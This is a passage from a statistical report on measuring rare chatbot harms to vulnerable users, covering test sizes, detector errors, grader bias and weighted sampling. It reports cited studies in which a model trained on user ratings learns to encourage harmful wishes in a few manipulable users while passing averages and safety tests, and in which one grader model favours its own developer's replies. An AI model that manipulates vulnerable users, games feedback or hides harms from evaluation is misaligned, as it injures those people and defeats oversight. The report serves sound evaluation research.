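The participants came from a broad population, and the effect held across their personality traits and attitudes to AI, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. But they did not study people with delusions or in a suicidal crisis, and they asked for relatively low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. They also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation. How strongly a person in crisis would prefer a harmful reply is still unknown, though Sharma and colleagues found that thumbs-up ratings in real Claude conversations also tended to favor harmful replies.

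Analyzing the group separately doesn't solve this problem. Suppose users with signs of psychosis rate the new version half a standard deviation higher because it agrees with their delusions. With 63 of them in each arm, the test has an 80% chance of finding a significant improvement, and with 250 the chance is above 99.9%. The extra data make the estimate of their satisfaction more precise, so the developer becomes more confident in a harmful version. Only an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's approval, such as a grader's judgment of the replies, can reverse the conclusion.

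Training on ratings can make the problem worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model from Meta on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug abuse or violence. Most gave a thumbs-up for sound advice, but some, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave one for encouragement to act on the temptation. The gameable users' background descriptions included clues, such as signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

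Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the trained model encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training or using a grader to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models and assumed that some people reward harmful replies, so their result can't show how often this happens in a real product. But it shows how a version could do well on every average while giving a few people harmful replies. The April update flattered everyone, so ordinary users noticed and complained. If only 2% of users had received the harmful replies, and had liked them, there might have been no complaints, and average ratings would have gone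 up.

### How overall scores hide bad moments

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. We can't tell from their preference which model was safer for them.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared three models on safety instead of preference: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a reasoning model called o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the next generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripted conversations with vulnerable people, such as a user with suicidal thoughts and a lonely retiree. Each script had ten user messages, and each model went through it five times. A language model graded the 2,100 replies on six qualities, from 1 to 10. The composite score is a weighted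 average of the six, with crisis detection weighted at 30% and advice safety at 20%.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Composite | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had statistically indistinguishable composite scores, although they behaved differently. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis but more likely to give advice that it should have left to professionals. After weighting, better crisis detection added about 0.24 points to the composite, and worse advice subtracted 0.08. With smaller changes in the other qualities, the net gain was about 0.13 points, well within the ordinary variation between conversations. A developer who looked only at the composite would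 have concluded that switching models made no difference to vulnerable users.

The average over a conversation hid even larger differences. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection over the whole conversation but only 3.6 on the second and third turns, when the teenager was first disclosing the self-harm. It missed the crisis at that point in two of its five attempts. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation with the lonely retiree, who came to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini stayed at about 9.9. Models usually recovered by the end of a conversation, which raised their averages, but a person at risk might have stopped writing before then.

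The users' messages in this comparison were fixed in advance, so they couldn't change in response to a bad reply as a real person's would. No clinician checked the grades, and the grading tool belongs to a company that one of the authors founded. The comparison didn't test the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, so the results don't show how that version would have handled a crisis.

The turn-by-turn results also rest on little data, because each model's score at a given turn of a script is an average of five replies. With 14 scripts, ten turns and six qualities, there are 840 possible comparisons between two models. Testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce around 40 false alarms even if the models were identical. The overall difference in crisis detection is more reliable because it draws on 70 conversations per model, but estimating the size of the gap on the self-harm script would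 take many more runs.

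## How large must a test be to detect a change in a rare harm?

OpenAI's graders found that ChatGPT's recent reasoning models broke the company's self-harm policy in 3.7 to 5.6 of every 100,000 turns, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If the rate were 5 in 100,000 and 900 million users each received ten replies a week, ChatGPT would give 450,000 harmful replies a week, and a version that doubled the rate would add another 450,000. Graders would have to read almost a million replies in a live test to have a good chance of detecting that doubling.

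### Comparing two rates

The earlier rule of 16σ²/δ² users per arm assumes that the outcome varies equally in both arms. This is a poor assumption for a rare harm. If a share p of replies is harmful, the variance is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p when p is tiny, so a version that doubles the harm also doubles the variance. The standard formula for comparing two proportions therefore gives each arm its own variance:

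n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of graded turns per arm, p₁ is the rate of harmful replies with the old version, and p₂ is the rate with the new one. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the earlier rule for 80% power in a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The square brackets contain the variances of the two arms, and the denominator is the square of the change to detect.

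For a rise from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the variances add up to about 0.00015, and the square of the change is 0.0000000025. Dividing the summed variances by the squared change gives 60,000, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 471,000 turns per arm. The earlier rule, which uses only the old version's variance, would have given 320,000, about a third too few.

*Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, uses a slightly different formula that sets the false alarm threshold from the average of the two rates. For a rise from 10% to 20%, it gives 199 per arm instead of 196. For rare harms, the two formulas give practically the same answer.

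| New rate (old rate: 5 per 100,000) | Graded turns per arm | Harmful replies expected, old version | Harmful replies expected, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per 100,000 (half) | 942,000 | 47 | 24 |
| 7.5 per 100,000 (50% more) | 1.6 million | 78 | 118 |
| 10 per 100,000 (double) | 471,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 50 per 100,000 (tenfold) | 21,000 | 1 | 11 |

As the last two columns show, detecting a doubling takes about 24 harmful replies in one arm and 47 in the other, however rare the harm is. Graders must read 471,000 turns per arm to find that many if the baseline rate is 5 per 100,000 turns, and 2.4 million if it is 1 per 100,000.

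The formula relies on an approximation that works best when both arms produce many harmful replies, but in the tenfold case the old version produces only about one. An exact calculation for such small counts gives about 79% power, so the 21,000 figure is about right. A small test can detect a tenfold increase in harmful replies, but a version that is 50% worse could pass several such tests.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between published rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 5.0 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4, which is about a quarter lower. Even if graders had read 700,000 replies from each model, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in four if both models had the same true failure rate.

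### When the harm occurs only in a small group

The previous section showed that averaging over all users dilutes a fall in a small group's satisfaction so much that a test might need 128 million users per arm to detect it. Counting harmful replies avoids most of this problem. Everyone's satisfaction varies, but users who show no signs of psychosis can't receive a bad reply to a delusion, so they all count as zero and add no noise.

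Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis, and that the new version raises the share of them who receive a bad reply from 10% to 20%. Across all users, the rate of this harm rises from 7 to 14 per 100,000. By the formula, the test needs about 336,000 users per arm, including about 235 who show signs of psychosis. If the developer could study only those users, it would need 196 per arm, and finding them would take 280,000 users per arm. Analyzing everyone therefore takes only 20% more users, compared with over 1,400 times as many in the satisfaction example.

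The main expense is finding those 235 people in each arm and grading the replies they received. Without a way to pick them out, graders would have to read the conversations of all 672,000 users across the two arms to judge replies to about 470 of them. A cheap detector could do the first pass, but the test would have to enroll more users to replace any members of the group it missed. If the detector found only 60% of the bad replies, each arm would need 560,000 users.

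Mistakes about ordinary users increase the required test size even more. If graders wrongly recorded a harmful reply for one ordinary user in 1,000, the measured rates would be about 107 and 114 per 100,000 instead of 7 and 14. The difference between the arms would be the same, but most of the recorded harm would be grading errors, and the test would need about 3.5 million users per arm. The advantage of counting harmful replies therefore depends on graders correctly recording zero for ordinary users.

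### Many messages from the same people

The 471,000 figure holds only if graded turns are independent, but turns from the same user are correlated. This correlation multiplies the variance by the factor given earlier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With ten graded turns per user (m) and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the required number of turns rises from 471,000 to 895,000.

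For a rare event, ρ is roughly the chance that a second message from the same user shows the event, given that a first one does. OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 suggest that one in seven messages from users with possible signs of psychosis or mania showed such signs, if those users wrote about as much as everyone else. That would make ρ roughly 0.14. It would be lower for harmful replies, since most replies to people in crisis are presumably acceptable, unless a chatbot that gives someone one harmful reply tends to give that person more.

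The correlation also limits what a developer gains by running a test for longer with the same users. However many turns each user contributes, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of users divided by ρ. An arm of 14,400 users with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to at most 144,000 independent turns, less than a third of the number needed to detect a doubling. The limit is higher if people have new crises during the test, because their later messages then resemble their earlier ones less.

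A developer can avoid the penalty by grading one randomly chosen turn from each user. This works for failures visible in a single reply, such as instructions for self-harm, but it would miss a delusion that the chatbot encourages gradually.

The same problem arises when one prompt produces several replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's safety test of Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five replies sampled per prompt (1,640 in all). The per-prompt rate is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. The per-reply rate is closer to what users experience, but nobody outside Anthropic can work it out because the company counted prompts, not harmful replies.

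### What a test with no harmful replies shows

When graders find no harmful replies, the rule of three gives the highest rate compatible with that result. Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harmful replies among n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

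If graders read 60,000 turns and find nothing, the rate is probably below 5 per 100,000. If they read 10,000 and find nothing, the rate could still be 30 per 100,000, six times the rate OpenAI found for self-harm.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If an arm of 14,400 users has no harmful replies to delusions, the upper limit is 3/14,400, or about 0.02% of users. But only about 10 people in that arm would show signs of psychosis. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using the rule only for samples above 30, and an exact calculation for 10 people gives an upper limit of 26%. The version being tested could therefore give harmful replies to a quarter of the people with delusions and still produce this result.

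*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns that "zero events detected" can't establish that a treatment is harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies, the upper limit on the true rate of harm doubles. Finding no harmful replies from a new version doesn't prove that it is safer than the old one, because the same test might have found none from the old version either.

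### The OpenAI and MIT trial of 981 people

In 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested how different ways of using ChatGPT affected people's wellbeing (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked paid volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each volunteer to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 finished, an average of 109 in each of the nine combinations. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

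With 109 people in each of two conditions, a simple comparison has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. Comparing all users of one mode with all users of another, about 327 people on each side, lowers this to 0.22. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for each person's starting score, which reduces noise and makes smaller differences detectable. Their trial was therefore large enough to answer their questions about loneliness and dependence.

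The trial could not have shown whether ChatGPT makes psychosis worse. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, the expected number of participants with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is 0.69, with about a 50% chance that nobody had any. Even if different people showed signs each week, the expected total over the month would be fewer than three people, spread across nine conditions. For explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the expected number is about 1.5 a week.

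The real numbers may have been even lower, because Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed their daily task three days in a row or answered a survey more than 72 hours late, and someone in a crisis is probably more likely to do either. They recruited only adults in the United States, so the trial provides no data on minors.

Recruiting only vulnerable people would have solved part of the problem. Even if all 109 people in each condition had shown signs of psychosis, the trial would have had only about 55% power to detect a rise in bad replies from 10% to 20%. The trial's 300,000 messages do not make up for the small number of people. Each person accounts for about 306 messages, and if the correlation between one person's messages is 0.1, all 300,000 carry as much information as about 9,500 independent messages.

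The clearest warning was that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), divided users into tenths by time spent, with about 98 people in each, and found significant changes for the worse in the highest tenths. It also analyzed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. It concluded that any effects probably fall on few people, so an average or a sample taken across all ChatGPT users could miss them.

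Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told them that some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The company did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

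The trial's size was a poor reason to ignore the link it found between heavy use and worse outcomes. A small sample can miss a real effect, but this link was strong enough to show up clearly among 981 people. A better objection is that participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. A randomized trial of the break reminder would have been one way to find out.

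### Test suites that provoke harm

Developers also test models on fixed sets of prompts written to provoke harmful replies, a practice known as red-teaming. These prompts produce harm far more often than ordinary conversations do, so the tests can be much smaller. Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model when the starting rate is 1%, compared with 942,000 turns when it is 5 per 100,000.

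Most public test suites are too small to detect even a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculated the power of eight of them to detect this change.

| Test suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

These figures match a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The two-sided test used elsewhere in this report would give a range of roughly 10% to 47%. A developer that runs XSTest on two models and finds no significant difference has learned very little about which is safer.

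Kaur based the assumed 1% rate on sparse published estimates, and the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. The percentages describe what a suite of a given size could detect and do not rank the suites by quality. At a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight suites have enough power.

A suite too small to compare two models may still be large enough to set an upper limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur notes that a model with a true rate of 1% has only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful replies to AdvBench's 520 prompts, so a result of zero is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. But a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of the same result. Ruling out rates that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has.

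Rates measured this way also don't carry over to real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A developer can use such a suite to learn whether a model has become easier to provoke into harmful replies, but needs real traffic to learn how many users will receive one.

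### Why a huge user base doesn't settle the matter

The number of users rarely limits such a test on a service as large as ChatGPT, which has close to a billion weekly users. The 672,000 users in the psychosis example are less than 0.1% of that total, and OpenAI could enroll that many in a day.

Test arms may still be too small to study narrower groups. If minors with signs of psychosis were one twentieth of everyone with such signs, the same test would need about 6.7 million users per arm. Developers have good reason to keep arms small, because everyone in the new arm receives a version whose risks are still unknown. They may also want to compare several new versions at once.

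Grading is a tighter constraint. Detecting a doubling of the self-harm rate requires 942,000 graded turns across two arms. A clinician spending two minutes on each would need about 16 years of full-time work, so developers use language models as graders. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting as the grader. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. A test with 700,000 graded replies split between two arms would have about 68% power to detect a doubling of the self-harm rate and 26% power to detect a 50% rise.

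Cost alone can't explain such limits. At five cents per grade, 942,000 grades would cost about $47,000, which a large developer can afford for an important release. The total rises when the developer tests many candidates for many harms, or grades whole conversations instead of single replies.

Privacy rules restrict which conversations a developer may use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. If people are more likely to choose a Temporary Chat when they write about suicide, the measured rate will be too low, and a larger sample of the permitted conversations will not correct it. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to analyze real ChatGPT conversations so that no person had to read them, and included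 only those in English.

Requiring consent shrinks the sample much further. Phang and colleagues believe that users should be told about any experiment on emotional wellbeing and opt in to it, particularly if it looks for psychological harm. They recruited paid volunteers for their own trial through an online research platform instead of enrolling ChatGPT's users automatically, so the trial's size depended on how many people agreed to take part and completed it.

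A developer also has a duty to stop a test that is hurting people. If a new version doubles the self-harm rate, it will have given about 47 harmful replies by the time the planned sample is complete, about 24 more than the old version would have given. If the failures are serious, the developer should not wait for the full sample. But each early check adds another chance of a false alarm. Checking five times at the usual 5% threshold raises the false alarm rate to about 14%, so a developer who wants to check often must either demand stronger evidence each time or accept more false alarms. Accepting more is reasonable when a false alarm would delay a release and a missed harm could lead to a death.

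Some harms are too rare to detect reliably, even with generous grading. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of a million would probably miss. By the rule of three, showing that such a failure is no more common than that would take 30 million conversations without a single case, more than 20 times as many as they analyzed across all four releases.

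## How can rare conversations be found and counted without bias?

To detect a doubling of a harm that affects 5 replies in 100,000, graders must read almost a million replies, most of them about recipes, homework or code. A developer can avoid most of this reading by running a detector, an automatic classifier, over all the traffic and grading only the replies it flags. But when a harm is rare, the harmless replies that the detector wrongly flags can outnumber the real cases, and the detector can also miss harmful replies. To get an unbiased count, the developer must also grade a random sample of the unflagged replies and weight each graded reply by the inverse of its chance of being selected for grading.

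### How a detector's mistakes swamp a rare harm

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of ordinary cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and depends on both the detector and how common real cases are.

Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 (0.01%) is harmful and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The table shows the results for a million replies from the old version and a million from a new version that doubles the rate of harmful replies.

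| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Ordinary replies flagged by mistake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,090 | 1,180 |
| Precision | 8% | 15% |

Only about 8% of the old version's flags are real, so doubling the harm raises the number of flags by only about 8%. A test comparing raw flag rates would need 2.2 million replies per arm to detect the doubling, compared with 235,000 if the detector made no mistakes. The extra replies are easy to collect, but they don't establish what caused the rise. Flags would increase just as much if the harm stayed the same and the detector wrongly flagged 0.109% of ordinary replies instead of 0.1%.

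Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has made these estimates daily for over a year, with language models as graders. They calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all detections are false. Missed cases matter less, because a grader that misses 10% of violations lowers the estimate by only 10%. They therefore write the grader's prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set level. When the measured rate suddenly rises, staff grade the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

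OpenAI accepts some false positives to improve recall. In a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, it compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in one message in 10,000. If that figure is simply the share of messages flagged, the detector wrongly flagged at most one message in 10,000, so its specificity was at least 99.99%. OpenAI may instead have checked the flagged messages or corrected the total, but it doesn't say which in the post.

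### Correcting the count

A developer who knows how often a detector is wrong can work backwards from the flag rate to the true rate. The standard formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies it to language models that grade other models:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

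The numerator subtracts the flags that come from ordinary replies, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for missed cases. In the example, the old version's flag rate is 0.10899%. Subtracting the 0.1% false-flag rate leaves 0.00899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.01%.

This correction works only if the developer knows the detector's specificity almost exactly. If the specificity is 99.9% but the developer believes it is 99.91%, the corrected rate is 2.1 per 10,000, more than double the true rate. If the developer believes it is 99.89%, the corrected rate is below zero. Estimating the specificity from 100,000 correctly labeled ordinary replies would still leave a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, as large as the harm rate. Reducing that error to 0.001 points takes about 10 million such replies, so the correction would require far more grading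 than the detector saved.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) ran into this problem when searching US police crash reports for records of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. At a prevalence near one in a thousand, any specificity "short of near perfection" makes the corrected count meaningless. The researchers therefore applied the correction only to reports that a search had already picked out, where the apparent prevalence was about a thousand times higher.

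A chatbot developer can do the same by having a grader check the detector's flags. Suppose the grader wrongly calls 1% of ordinary replies harmful. If it reads only the old version's 1,090 flagged replies, it adds about 10 false cases to the 90 real ones. If it reads all million replies, it adds about 10,000. (The real number among the flagged replies would probably exceed 10, because an ordinary reply that fooled the detector is more likely to fool the grader too.)

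The formula doesn't help when a detector finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that graded conversations in which software agents carried out transactions for customers. The grader caught only about a fifth of the types of failure. In one batch it flagged no conversations, so there was no flag rate to correct. A low rate from such a grader is an undercount, and people can't tell how large it is unless they also read conversations that the grader passed.

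### When the detector errs differently on the two versions

A developer comparing two versions in a live test might measure the detector's error rates once and apply the same correction to both arms. This gives a fair comparison if the error rates are the same in both arms, but if they differ, the correction can make the worse version look better.

Fiedler measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Any mismatch between the models is divided by J, so a poor grader magnifies it. Fiedler had two small language models answer exam questions and two larger ones grade the answers. On the biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one comparison, using one model's correction for both produced a confident result with the wrong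 sign. Fiedler advises developers to measure J separately for each model and not to trust a shared correction if the two values clearly differ.

For rare harms, a mismatch far too small for this check to find can reverse the result. Suppose the new version doubles the harmful replies from 100 to 200 per million, but the detector wrongly flags 0.09% of its ordinary replies instead of 0.1%, perhaps because the new version writes in a plainer style. The new version gets 180 correct flags and 900 false ones, or 1,080 in total, ten fewer than the old version. Applying the old version's correction to both counts gives an estimated 11% fall in harm, although harm has doubled. The J values of the two versions differ by only 0.0001, which no labeled sample of ordinary size could detect.

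Pinterest uses one calibration across its live tests because labeling a fresh sample for every test would be impractical. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) explains how the company learns from its daily labeled sample how an easily computed risk score relates to real violations, then uses the score to estimate the prevalence in each arm. This is reasonable when a test changes the order or selection of posts, because largely the same posts appear in both arms and each gets the same score in both. But a new chatbot model writes new replies, so the score may relate to harm differently in each arm.

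Graders can also be more lenient with some models than with others. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) collected 3,000 replies to scripted users of mental health, companionship and coaching chatbots, 1,000 each from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model from each company then graded all the replies from 0 to 5. Google's Gemini gave replies from Google's models an average of 4.14, while the other two graders gave the same replies an average of 3.16.

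Part of that gap is general leniency, since Gemini also scored the whole collection about 0.7 points higher than the others did. If all these averages use the same composite score, Gemini scored other companies' replies about 0.55 points higher than the other judges did, which leaves about 0.4 points of apparent favoritism. Unlike leniency towards every model, favoritism wouldn't cancel out in a comparison. Gemini also judged only 9.7% of replies in crises to be failures, while Anthropic's Claude judged 30.8% to be failures.

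A developer that uses its own model to compare two of its versions might avoid most of the favoritism, because both versions belong to the same family. The model could still miss the same kinds of failure in both. Keeman and Keeman argue for independent graders, but their company makes one, so they have some commercial interest in that conclusion. Their human reference ratings came from a single psychologist who had helped design the scoring.

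### Disagreement among clinicians

Clinicians disagree too. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental health situations, and any two of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If every clinician were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, this would mean each was right 82% to 87% of the time. That estimate assumes each reply has a right answer, but some of the disagreement may reflect differences of professional opinion.

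Mistakes at that rate make a real improvement look smaller. If a new model cut undesirable replies from 40% to 20% and clinicians were right 85% of the time, they would record a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of a third instead of a half. The clinicians found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The true reductions may have been larger if the clinicians made the same mistakes with both models. The comparison would be less reliable if clinicians recognized either model's style, and the post doesn't say whether they knew which model wrote each reply.

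### Oversampling and weighting

Oversampling means giving a rare kind of case a larger share of the graded sample than it has in traffic, then weighting the results to estimate the true rate. Suppose a million replies include 50 harmful ones, and a detector flags 10,000 replies, including 45 of the harmful ones. The developer can grade 10,000 replies, and the graders make no mistakes.

If the developer grades 10,000 replies chosen at random from the whole million, each one represents 100 replies. About 60% of such samples will contain no harmful replies, giving an estimate of zero. A sample with one harmful reply gives an estimate of 100. Over many samples, the estimates average 50, the true count, but the standard error is about 71.

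The developer can instead grade 5,000 of the flagged replies and 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones, then weight each harmful reply they contain by the inverse of its chance of selection. Graders read half of the flagged replies, so a harmful flagged reply counts as 2. They read one in 198 of the unflagged replies, so a harmful unflagged reply counts as 198. This estimate is also unbiased, and its standard error is about 32.

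Nearly all of this error comes from the five harmful replies that the detector missed. In 39 samples out of 40, the graders see none of the five, and the estimate is about 45, give or take 7. In the remaining sample they see one of them, and the estimate is about 243. Most estimates are therefore slightly too low, and a few are several times too high.

The table shows the standard error for detectors that flag 10,000 replies each but find different shares of the 50 harmful ones.

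| Detector recall | Harmful replies missed | Standard error with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 63 |
| 90% | 5 | 32 |
| 98% | 1 | 16 |
| 100% | 0 | 7 |

With 60% recall, oversampling is hardly better than random sampling. Improving the detector from 90% to 98% halves the error without any additional grading.

### Dividing the gradings

The developer can minimize the standard error by dividing the gradings in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For rare harms, this is roughly the square root of the product of the group's size and its number of harmful replies. That gives √(10,000 × 45) ≈ 671 for the flagged replies and √(990,000 × 5) ≈ 2,225 for the unflagged ones. About 23% of the gradings should therefore go to flagged replies and 77% to unflagged ones, although the unflagged ones contain only a tenth of the harmful replies.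 The standard error is then 28, compared with 32 for an even split.

Adding a second, looser threshold helps more. Suppose the detector can also pick out 90,000 mildly suspicious replies that contain four of the five harmful replies it missed. Dividing the gradings among the three groups by the same rule lowers the standard error to about 21. All of these calculations require a guess at the number of harmful replies in each group, which the developer can take from an earlier test and update.

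A developer who mainly wants to compare two versions could grade every flagged reply and ignore the rest. In the example, this always gives a count of 45 for those million replies, which is five too low but has no sampling error. If the detector finds 90% of harmful replies from both versions, both counts are too low by the same proportion. Detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 per 100,000 would then take about 523,000 replies per arm, but only about 10,500 gradings in total, compared with 942,000 for random sampling.

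But this design fails if the new version's harmful replies look different from the old one's. Suppose the new version gives 100 harmful replies per million and the detector finds only 45 of them. Both arms show 45, and the test misses the doubling. If the developer also graded 5,000 unflagged replies from the new version, they would have only a 24% chance of finding at least one harmful reply that the detector missed. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the detector's recall is similar for both versions, and collecting that evidence takes most of the grading that the detector was supposed to save.

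At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a finer version of oversampling. They sample each post with probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then weight each sampled post by the inverse of that probability. In three policy areas, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. The score only affects which posts get graded, so a poor score doesn't bias the estimate. When they made the score worse in a simulation, the estimates stayed accurate, but the confidence intervals widened by 27% to 63%.

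Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimates less precise. In the same simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and squaring it narrowed the interval by a further 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the plain score. Low-scoring violations were then so unlikely to be sampled that each one carried a very large weight when it was, like the unflagged replies that each count as 198. About 0.5% of the simulated posts were violations, 100 times the rate of 5 in 100,000 in the example here, so a chatbot developer would have to be even more cautious.

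*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) finds that dividing cases into groups before sampling is safer when suspicion scores are unreliable, while giving each case its own sampling probability is more efficient when failures are rare and the scores are good. The paper combines the two methods by dividing cases into groups and then sampling the most suspicious cases in each group more often.

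Some researchers avoid weights by keeping two samples. *RealCompanion* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, needed messages that a chatbot could answer well only by remembering something from earlier. A sample that reflected ordinary traffic contained only 40 of them, so the researchers added 364 more. They used only the ordinary sample to describe how common such messages were, and reported comparisons that depended on memory separately for each sample. This method is simple and hard to get wrong, but it is less useful for much rarer events. About 3.4% of the ordinary messages needed memory, whereas an ordinary sample of several thousand replies would usually contain no harmful reply to a crisis.

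### What sets of hard cases can show

Many developers collect conversations on which models often fail and score each new version on them without weighting the results. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each, scored by an automatic grader. The table compares the 15 August version of GPT-5 with the 3 October update on these sets and gives OpenAI's estimates of the change in real traffic.

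| Subject | Replies that met OpenAI's policy on hard cases, August to October | Fall in failures on hard cases | Estimated fall in failures in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% |

Like red-teaming prompts, these sets can show a difference between versions with very little grading. The smallest gain, from 77% to 91%, would be nearly nine standard errors if each version answered 1,000 conversations.

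But the sets can't show how often ChatGPT fails its users. A score of 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT gave bad replies to 73% of people with signs of psychosis, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that these error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If OpenAI had sampled the conversations from real traffic with known probabilities, it could have weighted them as in the earlier example and estimated the real rate. When staff choose a conversation because it is difficult, its probability of selection is unknown, so nobody can calculate its weight.

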